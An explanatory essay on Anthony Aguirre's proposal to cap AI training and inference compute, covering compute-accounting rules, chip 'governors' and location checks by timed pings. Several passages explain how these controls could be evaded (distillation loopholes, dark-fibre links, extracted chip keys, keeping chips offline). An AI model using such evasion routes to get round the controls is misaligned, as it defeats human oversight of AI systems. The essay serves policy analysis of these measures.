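# Compute accounting and verifiable AI chips in Anthony Aguirre's "Keep the Future Human"

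## What the essay proposes and why it relies on chips

*Keep the Future Human* is an essay on AI policy that the physicist Anthony Aguirre published in March 2025. Aguirre holds a chair in the physics of information at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and is president and chief executive of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit he co-founded. Since 2014, FLI has worked to steer AI and other powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. In October 2025 it organized a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe, and the signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The essay grew out of Aguirre's *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023). In both texts Aguirre writes that the opinions are his own and not FLI's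 official position, though in the 2025 essay he adds that they are compatible with it.

Aguirre argues that nobody should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He objects even more strongly to building superintelligence, his word for anything more capable than that. He expects humans to lose control of such systems, and he thinks narrower "Tool AI" could deliver most of the benefits people want. Much of his plan for stopping AGI relies on measuring and limiting computation.

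### Training, running and FLOP

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on up to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training. They give the network an example, score its answer, work out which small changes to the weights would have raised the score, make those changes, and repeat this a huge number of times. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference. Training is, roughly, a very long series of inferences with a small correction after each.

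Training and running an AI model both consist of arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers at a fixed precision. A training run is measured by its total FLOP, and a running model by its speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The well-known models of 2024 took about 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. Aguirre estimates that the same work would take around a billion years if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break.

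To illustrate speed, Aguirre uses the original GPT-4, which needed about 560 trillion FLOP for each token, a word or piece of a word. He estimates that a model must produce around seven tokens a second to keep up with human thought. At that rate, GPT-4 would use a few times 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. Models that reason at length before they answer use far more computation. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 used 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP on a single puzzle that a competent person might finish in 10 to 100 seconds. His proposal already limited running speed before such models existed, and their arrival made that half of it more important.

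### From the first version to four measures

In the November 2023 text, Aguirre already called for an indefinite hard limit on the computation used to train a neural network, and a limit on how fast the network runs. He called this closing the "Gate". In revisions from 2024, he described how hardware would verify the limit on computation. A remote "custodian", which would be or include the chip's manufacturer, would receive readings of how much a large cluster had computed. The cluster would need the custodian's licence to compute more.

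The March 2025 version kept these mechanisms and added four appendixes: definitions for counting computation, a staged plan for closing the Gate, a liability regime and a table of risk tiers. It also raised the training limit a hundredfold. The 2023 limit was about the level of GPT-4, and the new one was above any model trained by then.

The essay's policy chapter, *How to not build AGI*, proposes four measures. The first is compute accounting. A standards body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology would define how to count the computation behind a model, and developers of large models would report the totals to a regulator. The second is a pair of compute caps, one on the total computation behind any AI output and one on how fast a system produces outputs.

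The third measure would make whoever creates or operates a highly capable, general and autonomous system liable for harm it causes, without the victim having to prove fault. Every company involved would share the responsibility, and executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers could avoid these rules by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive, controllable or uses little compute. The fourth measure is a set of tiered safety rules. The lowest tier has no requirements, the middle tiers require registration and independent audits, and the highest requires advance approval of a developer's safety plan for systems that are strong in capability, generality and autonomy together.

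The caps depend on the accounting because a regulator cannot enforce a limit on a quantity that nobody has measured. The other two measures also depend on it, so a counting error would affect the whole scheme. A developer who wants the exemption for small models has to supply credible compute figures, and the top tier of the safety rules, in which Aguirre would prohibit a model outright, applies to models that exceed either cap.

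Aguirre wants to use the caps to prohibit superintelligence worldwide, and he wants the limit to be as clear as possible and one that rival governments can check. AGI is harder to define, and he concedes that compute is a crude measure here because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Unless the cap is quite low, he writes, it is unlikely to prevent an AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption. To address that danger, he relies mainly on liability, which he thinks legislators could clarify quickly, and on regulation, which takes longer.

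### The case for hardware

Aguirre's argument for working through chips starts from the premise that massive computations on deep neural networks are currently the only known way to build powerful general AI systems. If that holds, people can limit these systems by limiting the computation.

Software is harder to control than chips because a copy costs almost nothing, crosses borders instantly, and can be modified at once by its new owner. AI chips are physical goods, expensive and very hard to make. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that etch them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the vast majority of them (in 2023 Aguirre had written "essentially all"). A few companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, design the chips and build the hardware around them. Aguirre concludes that once a limit is law, checking compliance would need the cooperation of only a handful of large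 companies. Most buyers of ordinary computers would notice little, because their hardware was still very different from the kind used for advanced AI when he wrote.

This covers manufacture and first sale better than what happens afterwards, because the factory cannot control whether a chip changes hands, leaves the country or ends up in a larger cluster. Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, costly and difficult to produce, but notes a difference that helps regulators, which is that chips can carry their own security features. Many phones already have such features. They accept only approved operating software, keep fingerprints and face scans inside the device, and become useless to a thief once the owner reports them lost. Companies such as Intel and IBM also sell data centre machines with capabilities that they unlock remotely when the customer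 pays. In both cases, owning the hardware does not entitle a person to run just anything on it.

The most important feature is a private key, a long secret number that is unique to each chip and that nobody is meant to be able to read out. The chip combines a message with this key to produce a signature. The manufacturer can give anyone the matching public key, which lets them check that this particular chip signed this exact message. The check fails if even one character has been changed, and a forger without the private key has no practical way to produce a valid signature. A chip can also store a regulator's public key and use it to check whether a licence is genuine.

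A signature shows where a message came from and that nobody has altered it, but not that the message is true. If someone has tampered with the chip's operation counter, the chip will sign a false count. If someone extracts the key, they can sign whatever they like from any machine. The scheme's security therefore depends on how well the key and the counter are physically protected.

Keep the Future Human uses the word "governor" for whoever holds remote power over a chip, by default the company that sold it. Aguirre describes five functions that the governor could have:

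- Geolocation: the governor knows where a chip is and can restrict it or shut it off accordingly.
- Allow-listed connections: a chip can network only with the chips on an approved list, which caps the size of a cluster.
- Metering: the governor licenses a set amount of training or inference, and the chip needs new permission when that runs out.
- Speed limit: a model cannot run faster than a rate that the governor has set.
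- Attested training: a training run produces cryptographic proof of the code, the data and the amount of compute behind the model.

Several governors could share the power to stop a computation. If a licence needs signatures from N of M governors, any M − N + 1 of them can stop the computation by refusing to sign. For example, if three of five governors must sign, three refusals are enough.

Aguirre sketches the order of events in an appendix. The US government first asks companies to halt any training run that would exceed the cap. Within about a year, it requires them to register large runs and requires chipmakers to make big clusters depend on regular permission from a governor. The United States, China and the other countries with advanced chip factories then negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the final stage, the chips report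 their usage to both that agency and the governor. The 2024 revisions included the final sanction, which denies a licence to any system that would use more computation than the cap allows. Aguirre believes that current chips have what a first version needs, and that a robust version would require changes to later generations.

### Drawbacks that Aguirre concedes

In *How can we ensure AI safety going forward?*, a companion page to the essay, Aguirre writes that compute-based regulations "won't work forever". The price of hardware with the same performance falls by about 30 percent a year, according to the historical figure he cites. A fixed cap therefore applies to smaller and smaller clusters, and in time perhaps to single processors owned by people with no interest in frontier AI.

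Better algorithms also weaken the cap. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems improved at the same rate, he writes, a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long". After five years at that rate, a developer could match a model trained at the cap with about a hundredth of the computation, and cheaper hardware would cut the cost roughly sixfold further. The comparison with uranium is weakest here, because the amount a bomb needs does not keep falling in this way. Aguirre proposes letting the international agency lower the cap, which would extend the controls to still more ordinary hardware. He accepts that regulators might eventually have to stop relying on compute and judge systems by their capabilities and risks.

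The 2023 text also concedes that many smaller networks, carefully connected, might together amount to a superhuman system even if each stayed under a limit. The 2025 definitions partly address this by counting every model that contributes to an output.

Aguirre expects objections over privacy and surveillance, and replies that the governor would have access only to usage readings, with no direct access to data or models, through software that anyone could inspect. He also admits that within a single country the scheme "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation". He defends it as far safer than a merger between governments and the leading AI companies, which would give the state control of the most powerful AI software itself. This defense will carry little weight with readers who expect neither danger, because it argues only that one is less serious than the other.

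### FLI's submissions to the US government

FLI was promoting chip-based controls in Washington a year before the essay appeared, for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls, had asked for technical solutions that might let it exempt some advanced chips from its restrictions. In *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*, Chaudhry and Klein (2024) replied that smuggling was already undermining export controls and that a blanket ban on sales to China could not separate harmless uses from harmful ones. They argued that controls inside the chip could separate them, and would let American firms sell to low-risk Chinese customers. They pointed out that leading AI chips already have a module that holds encryption keys, and that Nvidia's H100 also has a secure enclave, an area of memory that even the machine's operator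 cannot access. They urged the bureau to consider requiring the enclaves and to support independent testing of them.

The same comment announced a project on hardware governance with Mithril Security, a startup that works with secure enclaves, and described a first demonstration on Intel processors.

On 14 March 2025, the month the essay was published, FLI sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan. In *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, Van Beek (2025) called for all advanced AI systems to have an off-switch that halts them automatically if they behave dangerously and that only a human can reset. A separate proposal on chips would require continually renewed licences for large clusters running the most sensitive models. The clusters would stop working without a licence, or if they detected that they had left an approved area. Van Beek presented these measures as a way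 to protect the presidency and keep American technology from adversaries. The submission asked for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, but not for a cap on compute.

The tools in these documents closely resemble the ones in the essay, but export controls restrain a rival, whereas Aguirre's caps would bind American companies as tightly as Chinese ones. The studies he cites for technical feasibility, from the research organizations RAND and CNAS, also concern export controls. He is aware of this and argues that the overlap with a global limit is obvious. The hardware does overlap, but a government that wants chips to report on a competitor's data centres may still refuse to have them report on its own.

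## Counting the computation behind a model

A chip can meter a model's computation only after someone has decided which computations belong to that model. Aguirre decides this in Appendix A of the essay, with a few definitions and five short examples.

### The definitions in Appendix A

The definitions are based on what Aguirre calls the compute causal graph. For one output of an AI model, such as a chatbot's answer, the graph is the set of digital computations that could have changed the output if their results had been different. It includes the arithmetic that produced the answer, the training that set the model's weights, and the work that prepared the training data. If another model wrote some of that data, the graph also includes that model's training, and the training of any model that supplied data to it. The tracing stops wherever a human has significantly changed the input. The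 total includes any earlier computation that had a physical route to the output, unless there is a clear reason to believe it made no difference.

Aguirre builds three quantities on the graph:

- Training Compute is all the computation behind a finished network, including data preparation, training and fine-tuning.
- Output Compute is all the computation behind one output, including the Training Compute of every network involved.
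- Inference Compute Rate is the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between the two outputs.

For a network trained on human-written text, Training Compute is the figure developers usually report. For a model that answers at a steady pace, the Inference Compute Rate is roughly the speed of the cluster running it. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, adds the compute used for that training and for preparing its data. If a model is distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a larger model, the total includes the compute used to train both. Trial runs that a person judged and discarded do not count.

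In an invented example of distillation, a company uses 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train a large model and 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> to generate text with it. The company then uses 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to train a small model on that text and 10<sup>24</sup> to fine-tune it. The small model's Training Compute is 4.33 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about 14 times that of its own training run, and 92 percent of the total comes from training the large model. The same 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> would also count toward a second small model trained on that text. If one product combined both small models, the 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> would count only once, because the graph is a set, in which each computation appears only once.

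Leaving the large model's computation out of the count would create a loophole, because a developer could pass most of that model's abilities on to small models with low official totals.

### Thresholds, caps and number formats

Keep the Future Human would require developers to report computation once it reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total or a running speed of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. It would cap the total behind any output at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and the speed at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, each a hundred times the reporting threshold. Developers would start by documenting good-faith estimates every quarter. The requirements would then tighten in stages until every output carried a cryptographically attested total and speed. Developers would also estimate the energy and money used to produce each output.

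A model qualifies for the small-model exemption from strict liability only if it uses no more than a tenth of the compute the caps allow, which means at most 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The small model in the example would not qualify, because its Training Compute exceeds that limit even though its own training run does not.

A cluster running at the reporting threshold of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s reaches the other reporting threshold, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, in 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or 116 days. Real clusters take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent of peak speed, the same job takes about 290 days.

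The caps have the same ratio, which affects AI agents that work for long periods and read their own earlier output. Each new output depends on the previous ones, so Output Compute keeps growing until a human significantly changes the input. An agent whose model took 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train would have 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP left under the cap, and at the maximum permitted speed it would use that up in less than 12 days.

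Aguirre equates 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 100 of its newer B200s. Whether this is right depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Fewer bits give more speed but less precision. An H100 peaks at about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which matches Aguirre's figure. A B200 reaches about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> in the same format, so reaching 10<sup>18</sup> would take around 440 of them. A B200 gets close to 10<sup>16</sup> only with 4-bit numbers, or with 8-bit numbers and a feature that skips zeros. The tenfold gap therefore seems to compare the two chips' speeds in different formats.

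A standard has to specify the number format, because otherwise the same machines can be above or below a threshold. A cluster of 600 H100s peaks at 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and at about 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> with 8-bit numbers. Under Aguirre's plan, a cluster capable of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s needs regular permission from a governor, so the owner's obligations would depend on which figure the regulator used. US export controls avoid this problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format. On that measure, a B200 counts as a little over two H100s in either format.

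### Web text and discarded trials

Appendix A is hard to apply to text from the open web, some of which is unlabeled output from language models. Unless a person has significantly changed such a passage, the computation used to train the model that wrote it counts toward the total of every network later trained on it. Suppose a collection of web pages contains unedited text from ten models that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each. Any network trained on that collection would already be at the 10<sup>27</sup> cap, however little computation its own training used. Most new models would inherit roughly the same total, so a regulator could no longer use it to tell them apart.

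Under Aguirre's definition, a developer could not dismiss a few stray pages by arguing that they made no real difference. The test is whether they could have changed an output, and the presumption is that they could. Aguirre also doesn't define a significant human change. Rewriting the passage presumably qualifies and correcting the spelling presumably doesn't, but it is unclear whether choosing the best of ten drafts would.

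Attested totals would help with text that models write after the scheme begins, because a developer could read the total in each document's tag. They would not help with text already online or text copied without its tag.

Discarded trials raise a similar difficulty. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model at 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP each and keeps the best, the 19 rejects affect the outcome, since a better score from any of them would have changed which version survived. Aguirre stops the count at a human choice, so if a person picks the version, the total is 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If a program makes the same choice from the same scores, all 20 runs count and the total is 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, even though the model is identical. A company could get the lower figure by having an employee approve the program's pick.

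This is becoming a practical question because AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If a standard treated all rejected trials alike, whether a person or an AI system rejected them, it would have to count all of them, which would penalise ordinary experimentation, or none, which would leave a huge automated search uncounted.

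### Counting rules already in use

Developers already have simpler rules to work with. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* offers voluntary recommendations from an association of large AI companies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) have more force, because they set out how the Commission applies the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The guidelines also treat training compute above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

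Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reported that the lower figure still applied in July 2026. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the rules. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The thresholds may change, since LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of them among the Commission's priorities for the year.

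The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute in two ways. They can multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed and the average share of that speed achieved, or they can calculate it from the model's design. For some common language models, the total is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 250 billion weights and 20 trillion training tokens takes about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the same as the small model's training run in the example.

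Both sets of rules weight every operation equally, whatever its number format. But anyone who estimates compute from chip-hours still has to use the chip's peak speed for the format used in training.

The biggest disagreement with Aguirre is over a model's ancestors. Applied to the invented example, the rules give these results:

| Does it count? | The essay | EU guidelines | Industry brief |
|---|---|---|---|
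| Small model's training run, 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, 10<sup>24</sup> | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating the data, 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Yes | Yes, unless the data are public | No rule |
| Training the large model, 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | No | No rule |
| Total FLOP | 4.33 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | At least 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The Commission leaves out public machine-written data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. This solves the web-text problem in Appendix A but creates a small loophole, since a company that publishes its generated text need not count the computation used to generate it. A much larger omission is the large model in a distillation, which accounts for nearly all of the thirteenfold gap between the EU total and the essay's.

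The Commission is stricter about discarded work than the Frontier Model Forum. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the computation for all 100. It does not count failed experiments that helped only through lessons that humans learned. This exemption has the same weakness as Aguirre's because it does not cover experiments that an AI system runs and learns from. The Forum excludes discarded versions, whoever discards them. It also treats a chatbot and a separately trained safety filter as two models, whereas Aguirre would add their computation together.

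The industry guidance is certainly less inclusive than Aguirre's proposal, as he says. He also calls it less precise, but for now it probably produces the more dependable number. Developers can follow the guidance using their own records, whereas Appendix A may require the training totals of rivals' models, which the rivals keep secret.

Neither set of rules was meant to support a prohibition. The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. At Aguirre's cap, 30 percent is 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is a very large training run. That tolerance is much too loose for deciding which models are illegal, though it is reasonable for deciding who must file paperwork.

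### Compute as a proxy for capability

Even a perfect count of computation is useful only to the extent that it indicates what a model can do. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, compute was a fairly reliable indicator when legislators drafted the AI Act. At that time, pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, took 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Developers now also rely heavily on distillation, generated data and reasoning training.

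Appendix A counts all of these, but it gives a large model's FLOP and a small model's FLOP the same weight. In the example, the small model ranks equal to one whose developer used 4.33 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train it directly, although a distilled model usually performs worse than the model it learned from. The EU count errs the other way, treating the small model as if it had learned everything from its own training run.

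UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that agents perform better when they can use more computation while working on a task, and that newer models make better use of it. This computation adds little to the total that is capped. Even 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP on a single puzzle, the upper estimate for OpenAI's o3, adds only 0.01% to the total of a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The speed limit has more effect. To solve that puzzle as fast as a competent person, o3 would have needed between 10<sup>19</sup> and 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, and the limit is 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s.

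Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. He added that these included some models that advanced the frontier, and that outside estimates of training compute had usually been too high. Most of the year's Claude models therefore used less than a tenth of the compute Aguirre's cap allows, unless larger models were used to train them.

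In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computation. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Outsiders are still guessing at both the number format used in training and the total computation. Nesov had earlier put one generation of Claude models at 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, assuming 8-bit training, but now guessed that Anthropic had used 16-bit numbers and half as much chip time.

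Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company had called 10<sup>26</sup> a starting point when it backed a California law, but its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold at that level could miss some capable models. The reporting duty Aguirre proposes also begins at 10<sup>25</sup>.

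### What better algorithms do to a fixed cap

The most useful estimate of how fast algorithms improve comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra computation, and b rises as algorithms and data improve. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, where the models in each family shared a training recipe. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six, each year.

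The estimate is rough, ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year depending on the Llama family. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models and assumed the rate is the same at every scale. A LessWrong analysis, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, argues for a much faster rate.

If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls by a factor of 216 in three years. A capability that takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at the start would take about 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> three years later. A cluster at the 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s threshold could perform that much computation in 54 days at full speed, and the training run would fall below the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at which developers have to report. A developer who stayed at the cap could build what would have taken 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP three years earlier.

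Aguirre would let the international agency adjust the cap in either direction. At the sixfold rate, the agency would have to cut the cap to about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP after one year, 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> after two and 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> after three to hold capability steady. The reporting threshold and the liability exemption would have to fall too. Governments would also have to agree on the rate, and the range Ho and colleagues found would justify a cap anywhere from 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP after the first year.

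The cap applies to outputs as well as new training runs, so lowering it can make existing models illegal. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be legal in the first year and illegal in the second, although it had become no more dangerous. The agency could exempt existing models, but any new model distilled from one of them would still exceed the cap, however weak it was, because its total would include the computation behind the original.

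Regulators who use compute only to decide which models to examine face pressure to raise their thresholds. The computation behind frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), so more and more models cross any fixed threshold. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either handle the growing number of models or raise the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds only to select models for closer scrutiny, and supplementing them with other measures. An error then leads to an unnecessary evaluation or a missed one, whereas an error under a hard cap bans a harmless model or permits a dangerous one.

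AI companies have begun to discuss limiting pre-training loss instead of compute. This loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company commit not to pass agreed levels of loss and other measurements until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Better algorithms do not weaken such a limit, because loss measures a result of training rather than the compute used. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted that loss does not capture anything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. Loss is also harder than compute for a rival government to check. A chip can count its own operations, but an inspector would have to test the model to confirm a loss figure, or trust the company that tested it.

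## Checking where a chip is

Geolocation is the first of the five functions Aguirre lists for a governor, and the closest to everyday use. The US government wants it because smugglers have kept delivering advanced AI chips to China despite export restrictions it began imposing in 2022.

### How chips go missing

Smuggled chips usually reach China through a third country. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into somewhere like Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, as a researcher explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In September 2026, C4ADS, a group that investigates illicit networks, reported that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through Southeast Asia and through purchases by universities.

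Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cited a CNAS estimate of 100,000 for 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. If all 100,000 were H100s, a single cluster of them would peak at about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, which is Aguirre's speed cap.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any chip diversion, but on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The Bureau of Industry and Security has no reliable way to learn where a chip goes after its first export.

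### Timing a chip's reply

The leading proposal is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. The check works like this:

1. A landmark server, whose location the verifier already knows, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
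3. The landmark stops the clock when the signature arrives, and uses the matching public key to confirm which chip signed.
4. The verifier converts the round-trip time t into a maximum distance, c × t / 2, where c is the speed of light. The division by two is there because the signal travels out and back.
5. Other landmarks repeat the check. Each one draws a circle around itself, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of them.

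The number has to be random and new each time. Otherwise the owner could save an old signature, or prepare one in advance, and send it from a computer beside the landmark.

Suppose the reply takes 10 milliseconds. Light covers 3,000 km in that time, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. Aguirre describes the same test in a footnote to the essay but gives a looser limit, that a reply within time r/c shows the chip is within distance r. This is true, but the signal has to travel both ways, so the chip must be within r/2.

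Whether 1,500 km is precise enough depends on how far the landmark is from the places it must rule out. Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,800 km from the coast of China's Hainan island, so a landmark there could rule out Hainan and the Chinese mainland with a 10-millisecond reply. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a single landmark there would need a reply in less than a millisecond to rule out China. Signing time also counts. If the chip took 2 milliseconds to produce its signature and the verifier made no allowance for it, the limit would grow by 300 km, and the Hanoi check could never succeed.

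GPS is far more precise, but its signals often fail to get through the walls of a data centre, and it is easy to fake. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in 2024, Brass and Aarne put the cost of faking a GPS position at as little as $200. They also looked at locating chips from nearby cell towers and wifi routers, which is accurate to between 50 and 500 metres in most urban areas but relies on insecure equipment and usually requires an added antenna. Timed replies are accurate only to between about 10 and 1,000 km, but they are much harder to fake and probably need no new hardware.

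### Delays, fast cables and copied keys

An owner can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply. The owner cannot make it look nearer as long as the key stays in the chip, because the chip cannot sign a number before receiving it. A chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur but is in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, needs at least 17 milliseconds to answer the Kuala Lumpur landmark.

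Delaying replies therefore does not help a smuggler pass the test. If every reply is very slow, the chip could be almost anywhere on Earth, and AI Frontiers points out that such a result would itself look suspicious. Innocent causes, such as a congested network, also slow replies. Since congestion can only add time, a verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply.

This one-sidedness holds only if the verifier uses the physical speed limit. Using the speed of ordinary internet traffic, which is slower because data takes detours and waits in queues, gives a tighter estimate but can make a chip seem closer than it is. If ordinary traffic on some route averages half the speed of light in fibre, the verifier would read a 10-millisecond reply time as a distance of 500 km. An owner with a direct private cable could get the same reply time from a chip 1,000 km away. IAPS warns about this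 use of "dark fibre", or cable that carries no public traffic. Even the 1,000 km limit assumes that the signal went through ordinary fibre. A radio link through air is faster, so only the full speed of light gives a limit that no owner can beat.

If someone copied the key, the method would fail, because a computer beside the Kuala Lumpur landmark could answer almost instantly while the real chip worked in Shenzhen. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at FLI, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the chip itself and is small and difficult to remove. Removing it would take highly specialized tools, which a determined government might well have.

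A smuggler can much more easily keep the chip off the internet. The landmark then gets no reply. The verifier learns that something may be wrong with the chip, but not where it is, and the chip keeps working.

### What two outside studies concluded

Brass and Aarne wrote that reliably locating any chip anywhere, against a skilled opponent, still had unresolved difficulties. They considered it easier to show that a chip is outside a restricted country, and thought this capability was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. They estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

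That figure looks low beside another estimate credited to the same institute. Transformer reported an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. At that price, $1 million would pay for about 13 landmarks for three years. The lower estimate might suit a small network around a few countries of concern, or one that borrowed existing servers, as a demonstration on H100 chips did with Google's cloud servers. Even the higher estimate is small next to the value of smuggled chips. AI Frontiers described a case in which smugglers moved more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

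*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is newer and more guarded. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found timed pings and physical inspections the most feasible. Pings did better than other forms of geolocation, inventory software, and inspections by video or mail. They also cost less than sending inspectors and scale better. *Tracking AI Chips* recommends a centralized ping system, with inspectors following up the leads it produces.

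CSET wants location checking centralized because a ping shows only where a chip is, and someone also has to know where it should be. If a chip has passed through three owners, the original seller may no longer know. CSET would have one body track every chip's intended location and a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. It would at first let companies choose their own methods, with the option of mandating a single one after a testing period.

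CSET expects such a system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. But it also finds "significant shortcomings" that limit the net value of the whole idea, and thinks they have received too little attention.

Both studies treat location as a tool for catching smugglers. Brass and Aarne thought that timed pings combined with a central chip registry would probably make large-scale cheating impractical for most non-state opponents. But Aguirre's worldwide compute cap would also have to hold against states, including some that could afford private cables and labs to extract keys.

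### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of representatives introduced a companion bill a few days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026.

The committee's text requires exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical device. Pings would qualify, but so would inspections of the buyer's site or statements from the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would choose the method, so even if the bill became law, landmarks might never send a ping.

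Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the committee's text with the original. Rehman has no legal training and wants a pause in AI development, but quotes the relevant clauses. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department a year, rather than 180 days, to bring in the first mechanisms, and moves the deadline for assessing stronger ones from one year to two. The department may then take up to two more years to require the stronger mechanisms, but it no longer has to require them. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, they might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

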